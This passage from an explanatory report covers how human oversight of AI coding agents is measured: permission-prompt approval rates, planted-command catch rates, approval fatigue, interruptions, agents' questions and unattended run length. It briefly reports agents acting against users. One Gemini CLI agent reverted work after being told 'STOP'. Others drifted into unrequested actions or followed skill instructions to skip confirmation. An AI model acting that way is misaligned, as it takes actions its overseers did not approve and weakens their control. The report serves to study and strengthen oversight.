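Gomes and McPeak contrast the 7% with some business customers who previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. But the 7% is a share of chats and an average across users, while the 40% is a share of actions at a few organisations that may have had unusually strict settings.

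Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the automated reviewer denied at least one action in about 10% of the Claude Code session transcripts that one team at the software company Gusto analysed. This is a different measure from Cursor's 7%. Claude can often continue after a denial without involving anyone, so denials probably led to a question for the user in a smaller share of sessions.

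### Comparing the published figures

| Product | Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Population | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 15.8% | Permission prompts | Tool calls | Interactive command-line sessions, one week | Published November 2026 |
| Kiro | 97.1% | Prompts approved | Prompts | Same sessions | Published November 2026 |
| Kiro | 13.4% | Sessions started with every tool trusted | Sessions | Same week | Published November 2026 |
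| Kiro | About 30% | Actions the automated reviewer judged | Actions | Amazon's internal users, one week | Published November 2026 |
| Kiro | About 2% | Actions sent to the user | Reviewed actions | Same internal users | Published November 2026 |
| Claude Code | 93% | Prompts approved | Prompts | Users; sample not published | Published March 2026 |
| Claude Code | 97% | Prompts approved | Prompts | Users; sample not published | Published August 2026 |
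| Claude Code | 39% | Plans rejected | Plans presented | Users; sample not published | Published August 2026 |
| Claude Code | 49.5% | Users with a hand-made shell allow-rule | Users | Active command-line users | June 2026 |
| Claude Code | 62% | Users who ever bypassed prompts or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users | Users; sample not published | Published August 2026 |
| Claude Code | 25% | Sessions started with prompts bypassed | Interactive sessions | Users; sample not published | Published August 2026 |
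| Claude Code | About 10% | Transcripts with a reviewer denial | Session transcripts | One team's analysis at Gusto | Mid-May to August 2026 |
| Cursor | About 4% | Actions blocked | Reviewed actions | Users of Auto-review | Mid-2026 |
| Cursor | About 7% | Chats with at least one interruption | Chats | Users of Auto-review | Mid-2026 |

These rows can't be ranked by human oversight because their denominators range from single tool calls to people, and even rows with the same denominator come from different products.

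Products differ in what triggers an approval prompt. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode by default allows nearly everything inside the project folder and prompts mainly for files outside it or files likely to hold passwords. Such defaults affect approval rates as well as the number of prompts, because people have more reason to refuse when they are prompted only about unusual actions.

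Sandboxes change the number of prompts as well. Anthropic reports that adding one to Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84%, and Cursor found that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Prompts per action fell in both cases without any change in how carefully people read them. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on separate machines, never ask for approval. A company that moved half its work to them would halve its prompts per action even if its staff treated the remaining prompts as before.

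Automated reviewers also differ in how they handle doubtful actions. GitHub (2026) describes a reviewer for its Copilot agent that approves clearly safe requests and sends the rest to the user. Claude Code's reviewer blocks risky actions and usually leaves the agent to find another way. If both became stricter, Copilot users would answer more prompts, while Claude Code users might notice only that the agent took longer.

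The figures are more useful for tracking one product over time, provided the sandbox, the default mode and the kind of work stay the same. The four rates need to be reported together. If prompts per action fall while the share of actions allowed by rules rises by the same amount, users have probably saved more rules. If the share that nobody allowed rises instead, more sessions may be running with prompts turned off.

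## Testing whether people pay attention to what they approve

When nearly all proposed actions are harmless, a high approval rate such as Claude Code's 97% can't distinguish attentive people from inattentive ones. If one permission prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, and someone who presses "allow" without looking approves 100%.

More generally:

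refusal rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Here *d* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* is the share of those that the person refuses, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the person refuses. If *d* is 0.1%, going from no attention to perfect attention raises the first term by a tenth of a percentage point. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, so on that assumption nearly all the actions they refuse would be harmless.

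The key measure is the catch rate, *c*, which is the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. It can rarely be calculated from ordinary logs, because dangerous prompts are uncommon and nobody has labelled them. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 50 a day sees a dangerous one about every 20 working days. Measuring the catch rate in a reasonable time therefore requires planted tests, in which someone inserts a proposal they know is dangerous and records the reviewer's answer. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted proposals canaries and treat a missed one as direct evidence that the overseer's judgement has weakened. A single miss is weaker evidence than that, because it doesn't show how the same person would have done a month earlier.

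### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of Claude Code's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

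The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the reviewer alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137 and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
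|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company that used the automated reviewer and also had a person approve every action would have stopped 943 of these commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone, and the person would have to answer every prompt. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. If their misses had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16, and the combined rate would have been 90.5%. The commands the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a second check of this kind adds less than the two separate catch rates suggest.

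That calculation assumes people would behave the same way with a reviewer behind them. They might relax further, knowing that something else is checking.

The study also gives evidence of approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late refusal rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when the command appeared. If it appeared after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who answered fastest, and part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

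### What could have biased the result

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. This probably lowered the human catch rate, because people have less reason to protect files that aren't theirs and find it harder to notice an out-of-place command in code they don't know. A smaller effect works in the other direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, so they may have read more than a developer would when working on their own project, with a deadline and an agent they have trusted for months.

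Nothing real was at stake, which would also tend to lower the human figure. A tester who assumed the machine was disposable could sensibly approve a destructive command, and someone paid to finish a session gains little by stopping to investigate.

Anthropic develops the automated reviewer and was about to make it the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. An outside vendor recorded the answers, so the choice of commands is a bigger concern than errors in the human count. Anthropic built the reviewer to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands came from the same categories, the test favoured the reviewer, and 89% overstates how often it would catch dangers that nobody anticipated. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides a partial check. It inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions,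 and the reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic to help strengthen the reviewer.

The choice of clearly dangerous commands may also have flattered the humans. People would presumably catch fewer of the subtle ones.

Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer refused in the study. Without that number, a catch rate is incomplete, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%.

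These biases are hard to quantify. The human rate on real projects could plausibly be two or three times as high as 13.6%, which would still be less than half the reviewer's rate. The 13.6% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a company's own staff, but the gap is large enough that considerable bias wouldn't eliminate it.

### The catch rate depends on the prompts

People did much better in the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the group that only answered prompts, 34 people without software backgrounds judged 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

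Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. The prompts described each action in plain language instead of showing a command. There were only 18 prompts, so participants had little time to tire. Overreach appeared in 39% of the prompts, so participants soon had reason to look for it. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

Approval also varied widely between actions, which the averages don't show. Of the 34 participants, 30 approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had asked for, but only 7 approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some participants may have been glad of the phone call, and a planted action is a poor test of attention if a careful person might reasonably want it.

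In another group, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 prompts, so there was no sign that fewer, better-chosen prompts make people more careful. The experiment was too short to test whether fewer prompts would help someone who answers hundreds a week.

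### Review time per action

Planted tests are rare by design, so an organisation also needs a measure it can take every day. If the log records when each prompt appeared and when the person answered it, the organisation can calculate the response time for every prompt. Dividing the total response time by the number of actions that ran gives the review time per action. If a developer answers 150 prompts in an average of four seconds each while the agent makes 1,000 tool calls, the review time is 0.6 seconds per tool call.

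But one long delay can distort the average. If a developer answers eight prompts in two seconds each, one in 20 seconds, and the tenth after half an hour at lunch, the mean is just over three minutes and the median is two seconds. Capping each response time at two minutes lowers the mean to about 16 seconds, but a different cap would give a different mean, so anyone who publishes a capped mean should state the cap. It is better to publish the distribution: the median, the fastest and slowest tenths, and the share of answers given too quickly for the person to have read the prompt. Response times can also overstate attention when several agents run at once. Three prompts that wait together for a minute add up to three minutes of waiting, though the person spent at most one minute on them.

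A floor for reading comes from the length of the text:

shortest possible reading time = words shown ÷ fastest plausible reading speed

Adults typically read about four words of ordinary prose a second. Even at a very generous ten, a 30-word prompt takes at least three seconds to read, and commands are denser than prose. Someone who answers faster than this minimum did not read the whole text in that time. They may not have needed to if they had approved the same test command 40 times that week, so the minimum should apply only to text that is new to them.

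A response time above the floor is weak evidence of attention, because the person may have been looking at something else. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study in which people supervised a coding agent on short Python tasks with planted defects, cautions that someone who does little on screen may be thinking hard and that a busy reviewer may be superficial. Its participants also differed so much that a single threshold may not work for everyone. Comparing people with their own past behavior avoids part of this problem. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, and for review times that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex.

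People can also read an approval prompt without understanding what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files.

In the overreach experiment, the people who answered all 18 prompts spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each, and caught three-fifths of the overreach. This is only one rough point of comparison, but a team that spends a median of one second on prompts of similar length has little reason to expect the same catch rate.

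### Review times for AI-written code

Studies in 2026 also measured longer reviews, mainly of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague can inspect before they become part of the main program. These figures show that elapsed time can be a very poor measure of attention.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that set out to double its output with AI. After the company announced the target, and after adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge (when the change is accepted) than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments. Taken alone, this looks like closer scrutiny of AI-written code.

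But across the company, the number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals stayed near 50% of all pull requests, so their share of human-reviewed pull requests rose from a little over half to roughly seven in ten. He and colleagues attribute the longer times to work piling up because reviewers' capacity had not kept pace.

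The same divergence appears within individual reviewers. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, most likely because requests sat in a queue. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

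Yu and colleagues think reviewers became habituated, which is approval fatigue over months instead of hours. They point out that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they argue that better code alone would not make reviewers comment less, but it might, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write about. Planting a defect would help separate the two explanations, because the defect stays the same as the agents improve.

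The time before a decision sometimes involves no human at all. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, found that projects took a median of 1.2 hours to accept a fix and 24.3 hours to reject one. The rejections included 37 that the agent Devin itself closed with a standard message about inactivity.

The share of changes that get any human review avoids the queue problem, but a formal review can still be a single click. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses this share as a stand-in for attention in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which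 suggests that a few prolific contributors produced much of it.

### What developers say about their own attention

Surveys can cover habits that no log records, but they rely on people's own accounts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 64 of those 105 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, a difference well within sampling error.

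The 61% includes every respondent who was lax about at least one of the seven types of action in the survey. For individual types, the share ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be reasonable. But the survey does show that managers can't assume people who review code carefully also approve actions carefully. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review can miss it.

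Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many stories they hear and how many actions they approve. People who inspected the changed lines of code were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. The survey can't show whether this habit makes people more careful or whether people who are already careful tend to adopt it.

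*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 40.2% said that they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers, and 69.2% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least ten of the people who let agents run with little monitoring also intervene when necessary, presumably on different tasks.

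When asked about permission prompts, 47.7% of respondents said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate. But when asked about their attention to permissions in general, 70.1% said they paid close attention. The two measures of careful attention differ by more than 20 points, which is a good reason not to use either as a catch rate.

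Over three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider access. If they do, they should catch an obvious deletion more often than a dangerous command that looks routine, so a test that plants dangerous requests should include both.

### A planted test that runs nothing harmful

An organisation that can modify its agents' harness could measure its own catch rate as follows.

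1. Ask people who know the systems to write the planted commands. An attentive colleague should refuse every one, for example because it deletes the backups of a customer database. Write some obvious ones and some subtle ones, and report them separately. Add some unusual but harmless commands, to measure how often people refuse what they should allow.

2. Change only what the person sees. The harness holds back the agent's real request, displays the planted text and records the answer without executing anything. The model never receives the planted text. Afterwards the harness shows the real request as a new prompt, since the person has not yet approved it. An answer of "don't ask again" must not save a rule. The text should also name plausible files and servers that don't exist, in case someone copies the command and runs it by hand.

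3. Choose the position at random before the session begins, by prompt number and not by the clock. To test for fatigue, use the 10th and the 60th prompt, and compare only sessions that reached 60 prompts. Otherwise the late group will contain only people who have long sessions.

4. Keep the tests rare, perhaps one per person per month. People who expect a trap will look for it, and the result will be better than their everyday attention.

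5. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when, and reveal each one as soon as the person has answered. Someone who has just refused to delete the backups will otherwise start investigating an attack.

6. Count every response that would have stopped the command, including halting the agent or asking what the command does before deciding. Record unanswered prompts separately. Label the tests in the log so that they don't enter the ordinary approval rate.

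7. Give the same commands to the automated reviewer, with the same conversation as context, and fill in the four cells of the table above.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance, and that people may start working just to score well on the measure. Reporting team totals and withholding individual results from managers would reduce both risks.

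Small teams will need months to collect enough tests. With 50 tests and a true catch rate near Anthropic's 13.6%, the margin of error is almost ten percentage points either way. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall as large as the one from 17% to 5%, a team needs about 100 tests at each position. A team of 20 people, with one usable test per person per month, would take ten months to run those 200 tests.

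## Counting human interruptions and questions from the agent

A log should count human interruptions separately from the times the agent stops to ask a question, because only the interruptions show that a person noticed something. Refused permission prompts need a third count, because the harness had already stopped the agent before the person refused.

### How often people interrupt and agents ask

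In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, Claude Code users with around 10 sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted in about 9%. The experienced users also let more actions run without individual approval. Anthropic sees both differences as part of the same shift in how users supervise.

The default settings at the time explain part of the rise. A new user in manual mode could refuse a bad command at the prompt, while someone who had turned prompts off had to interrupt the agent to stop it. Longer turns could explain the rest. If every action carries the same chance of an interruption, 84% more actions per turn is enough to raise the interruption rate per turn from 5% to 9%. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway.

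Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Human interruptions also increased with complexity, but more slowly, and were less frequent than Claude's questions. This suggests that the model can detect some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

An independent dataset shows the opposite pattern, with users interrupting more often than the agent asked for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026.

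Different definitions may account for much of the disagreement. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with Claude Code's question tool, and a count of that tool's calls would miss questions the agent writes as ordinary text at the end of a turn. The reasons Anthropic lists for an agent stopping include requests for test results and passwords, which the agent could easily write as ordinary text. The kind of work also matters. Agents in *SWE-chat* asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested.

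Both interruption rates leave out the most common way these developers steered their agents, which was to let the agent finish and then object. Users did this after roughly 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that it had failed. The 46% is approximate because a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human judges on 79 of 100 test prompts. Objections after the turn were still about ten times as common as interruptions during it.

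### Per turn, per action or per hour

An analyst can divide the same interruptions by three measures of activity:

interruptions per 100 turns = 100 × interruptions ÷ turns

interruptions per 1,000 actions = 1,000 × interruptions ÷ tool calls

interruptions per agent-hour = interruptions ÷ hours the agents spent working

These rates can move in opposite directions when turns grow longer, as in this invented team's log.

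| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tool calls | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Agent-hours | 20 | 50 |
| Interruptions | 60 | 90 |
| **Per 100 turns** | 6 | 9 |
| **Per 1,000 tool calls** | 6 | 3 |
| **Per agent-hour** | 3 | 1.8 |

In September, people intervened 50% more often per turn but 50% less often per action, counting each tool call as an action. Each turn contained three times as many actions as before. The rate per action belongs in an oversight ratio. The rate per turn is better for judging how often a request goes wrong, but it should be reported with the typical turn length.

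The totals published in *SWE-chat* allow a rough conversion to rates per tool call. Agents made about 8.7 tool calls per user prompt, and users interrupted 4.5% of turns, which is about five interruptions per 1,000 tool calls. Agents used the question tool in 8,601 of 1,996,558 calls, or 4.3 per 1,000. The interruption estimate combines a rate for Claude Code with tool calls from every agent in the dataset, so it is too rough to show that interruptions were more common than questions.

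Interruptions per agent-hour fall sharply when one person runs several agents. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the top 1% of Codex users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day by June 2026. Someone who interrupts 12 times a day averages two interruptions per agent-hour if their agents work six hours in total, but only 0.2 if they work 60. The person interrupts equally often during their working day in both cases, so a team that runs agents in parallel should also report interruptions per hour of human working time.

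### Why people and agents stop

Anthropic had Claude work out the reason for each stop in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, then group similar reasons together.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
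| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least 19% of interruptions happened because the person had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed their mind, not because of a fault in the agent's work. Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval before an action. Most of the others concerned preferences or missing information, so an agent that asks many questions doesn't necessarily consult people before it does something dangerous.

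In *SWE-chat*, the step in which Claude Code presents a finished plan makes up 0.1% of tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the agent before it changes any code. Analysts should count these interruptions separately, because stopping an agent at that point is closer to rejecting a proposal than to catching a mistake in progress.

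### How developers intervene while an agent runs

Interviews that Dhanorkar and colleagues published in June 2026 help explain why a conscientious developer might rarely interrupt an agent. Most participants never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked. They looked when a run was unusually long or a conversation had gone on for many exchanges. One participant had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

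Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that participants watched so little because they had already divided their work into small tasks. Participants focused on planning and reviewing, which an interruption count doesn't measure. They also had reason to doubt the agent's running commentary. One estimated that the agent was wrong about its own reasons a tenth of the time but still sounded confident.

When a developer gives up on correcting an agent, stops it and starts again with a new prompt, a log may record this as one interruption and an unrelated new turn. People who delegate longer tasks may watch more than these participants did, because a mistake can do more damage before they review the work.

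People who run several agents can also miss when one needs their attention. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes developers who clicked between sessions, looked for activity indicators that had stopped moving, and sometimes found an agent waiting for an answer to a question. Participants most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, although both needed immediate attention.

### What a change in the interruption rate means

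More interruptions may mean that people are watching more closely or that the agent's work has got worse. Fewer may mean that the agent has improved, that people trust it more than they should, or that nobody is watching. Knowing the agent's error rate narrows down the possible explanations.

| | Few errors in the finished work | Many errors in the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| **Many interruptions** | People catch mistakes in time, or stop work that was going well | The agent performs badly and people catch only some of its mistakes |
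| **Few interruptions** | The agent is competent, or its tasks are easy | People are absent, inattentive or too trusting |

The error count must come from a check that doesn't depend on the user, such as a second person's review of a random sample of finished tasks. If the count includes only errors that users report, a team that has stopped checking the agent's work will have few interruptions and few recorded errors, and its agent will appear excellent.

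Two studies show interventions falling because agents performed better. *Wink* (2026) reports a live trial of a system that helps a coding agent recover from its own misbehaviour. Engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. *SWE-Together* (2026) replayed real coding sessions with a simulated user and found that more capable agents needed fewer corrections. The simulated user was always attentive and present, which rules out boredom and absence as explanations but also makes the result a poor guide to what a fall means among real users.

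*SWE-chat* shows that code can be less secure even when users interrupt the agent about as often as usual. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users interrupted and objected about as often as in other sessions. Yet those mostly agent-written sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The size of the gap is uncertain because an automatic scanner counted the weaknesses, and a single rule about software build settings produced a third of its findings.

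An interruption can also fail. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incident reports, describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI who typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command that reversed its changes without checking for unsaved work. A log that only counts interruptions would treat this incident as successful oversight, so logs should also record which actions ran after each interruption and whether the person had asked for them.

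### Judging the agent's questions

The number of questions an agent asks says little about whether it asks the right ones. Three shares say more:

useful share = questions whose answer changed the agent's work ÷ questions asked

unnecessary share = questions the agent could have answered from information it had ÷ questions asked

missed share = needed questions the agent did not ask ÷ needed questions

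The first two need not add up to 100%, because the answer to a reasonable question can match what the agent would have assumed. To find out whether an answer changed the work, an evaluator can restart the task in a copy of the project from the point where the agent asked, tell it to use its best guess, and compare the results. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses a stricter score that also requires the agent to make progress with the answer, since an agent can ask a good question and then fail to use the reply.

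Unnecessary questions are common in tests. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out web tasks for simulated users who sometimes left out requirements. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned an omitted requirement. In an example from *EA-Bench* (2026), the task file stated that a credit against a bill was currently effective, but the agent asked whether the credit had been applied or was still pending.

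Such questions take up users' time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during design or security work. But a question that repeats a known fact is sometimes worth asking. If a user has told the agent to delete a customer table, "Delete the customer table?" adds no information, but it lets the user notice that they named the wrong one. Evaluators should count confirmations of damaging actions separately.

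Missed questions are harder to see because they leave no entry in the log. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks lack a detail the agent needs, and two agents each ask a question on 30 tasks. Their question rates are identical, but the first agent fails to ask on five of the tasks that lack a detail, while the second fails to ask on 20. *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods that asked about equally often varied considerably in how well they judged when to ask. *iPrefBench* (2026) found that agents operating phones phrased questions well when they asked, but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask.

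Attempts to make an agent miss fewer necessary questions can lead it to ask more unnecessary ones, and vice versa. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that rely on the model's own judgement often fail to ask necessary questions. An older method generates several versions of a program and asks a question when they behave differently, which produces many unnecessary questions.

In real logs, the user's next correction is the best place to look for questions the agent should have asked. If the user supplies a fact that they knew from the start and the agent had no way to find, the agent should probably have asked for it. The 32% of interruptions in which people gave Claude missing context or corrections must include some such cases. An organisation can also remove one essential detail from each of a set of test tasks and count how often the agent notices.

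Even a good question from an agent helps only if a person answers it. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents raised 125 issues for the user. Another agent, acting on the user's behalf, resolved 96 of them, and the other 29 reached the human. In *Everything but the Software* (2026), 36 of 5,372 coding sessions that ran without interactive input ended on a question about permissions or the environment, and 35 of those 36 left the source code unchanged. These questions stopped the work but led to no oversight within the session.

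Clarifying questions may also make people less critical of the result. In an experiment with 180 participants, *Is That Clear?* (2026) compared people whose AI system asked clarifying questions with people whose system did not. Those who had answered questions said afterwards that they had noticed the error in 40% of faulty responses, compared with 50% in the other group. The gap is about as large as its margin of error, so the effect is worth testing for but not proven. If it is real, a team whose agents start asking more questions should check whether its reviewers are catching fewer errors.

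### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

A skill that the user downloaded can make an agent ask fewer questions. A skill is a reusable package of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches its description, and people copy skills widely. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub repositories for instructions that reduce human control. They found at least one such instruction in 5.8% of the skills, or about 88,000. Instructions that add human control appeared in 16.9%.

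These counts come from a search for phrases such as "without asking", followed by a classifier trained on about 1,700 passages that one researcher had labelled or reviewed by hand. In a separate test set of 400 passages, the classifier found 61% of those that reduced control, and 70% of the passages it flagged did reduce control. The phrase search probably caught only about a third of such instructions, although that estimate has a very wide margin of error. The true number of skills is therefore probably higher than 88,000.

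Not all of these instructions suppress questions to the user. In the hand-labelled sample, 33.9% dealt with permission flags, for example by telling the agent to run a program with an option that answers "yes" to its prompts. Another 27.4% told the agent to skip confirmation, and 16.0% told it to keep going where it might have stopped. Some of these instructions are sensible, such as telling an agent to rerun tests until they pass. But 70.1% of the instructions applied unconditionally, so a line meant for an automated test server also applies on a live system.

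Skills that could do more damage were more likely to contain instructions that reduced oversight. Among skills with similar amounts of language about oversight, those that used administrator rights had about 1.7 times the odds of containing these instructions, and they were less likely to contain instructions that added control. About 12,500 skills reduced oversight and also did at least one of the following: used administrator rights, used destructive commands, or ran code straight from a download.

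Only 2.4% of the groups of near-identical skills that contained these instructions accounted for half of all the copies, and people who edited a copy rarely changed its instructions about oversight. One revision to a popular skill could therefore make agents ask many users questions less often, even if none of those users chose this and the model stayed the same.

Sanko and Tian studied the instructions in skills, which agents may not always follow. A permission prompt that the harness enforces will appear even if a skill includes an instruction not to ask. To measure how skills affect the rate of questions, an organisation can record which skills each session loaded, then compare question rates on similar tasks with and without them.

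## Measuring how long agents run without a person

Unattended run length is the time an agent works between one point of human involvement and the next. A run ends when the agent finishes, stops to ask a question, or fails, or when a person interrupts it. A log should record which of these happened, because a failure ends the agent's work without involving anyone. If an agent crashes at midnight and a developer finds it at 9 a.m., the run ended nine hours before a person was involved.

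Most published figures, including Anthropic's for Claude Code, measure the length of a turn rather than how long the agent runs without a person. A permission prompt does not end a turn, so a ten-minute turn in manual mode may include a dozen approvals, with the agent never running more than a minute without human input. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated reviewer on than under the previous default, because sessions pause less often. That increase could occur even if turns stayed the same length.

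Analysts also treat waiting time differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use at OpenAI and elsewhere, counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses as agent time and removes longer ones. Baumann and colleagues remove idle periods of more than two minutes when they calculate session time. If an agent works for ten minutes, waits 25 minutes for an approval and works for another ten, the 30-minute cutoff gives 45 minutes and the two-minute cutoff gives 20. If the log records when each prompt appeared and when someone answered it, analysts can subtract the actual wait instead of using a cutoff.

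### Why an average misleads

Most turns are short. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, was about 42 minutes. Baumann and colleagues found a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. Nine in ten of the turns they studied took less than 90 seconds.

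An average hides changes in the few long turns. Suppose a team's agents complete 1,000 turns in a month, of which 990 last 45 seconds, nine last 20 minutes and one lasts 45 minutes. The mean is 58 seconds. The next month, only the ten longest turns change, each doubling in length. They now account for 38% of the agents' working time, up from 23%. But the median is still 45 seconds and the mean rises only to 72 seconds, which could be mistaken for a slight slowdown in ordinary turns.

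The 99.9th percentile would show this change, but estimating it takes a lot of data. For a team with 1,000 turns a month, it depends almost entirely on the longest turn. Even the 229,000 prompts that Baumann and colleagues collected include at most about 230 turns above it, so a few developers who often run long turns could shift the figure. A small team would do better to report the 95th percentile and the share of agent time spent in runs longer than, say, 30 minutes.

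New users can also lower the percentile. If newcomers double the total number of turns but start only short ones, a length that 1 in 1,000 turns used to exceed is now exceeded by only 1 in 2,000. The percentile nearly doubled in late 2025 and then dipped in early 2026, and Anthropic suspects that rapid growth in its user base contributed to the dip.

### Runs that have not finished

The longest runs are the most likely to be unfinished when data collection ends. Leaving out unfinished runs, or treating them as if they had ended at that moment, makes runs look shorter than they are.

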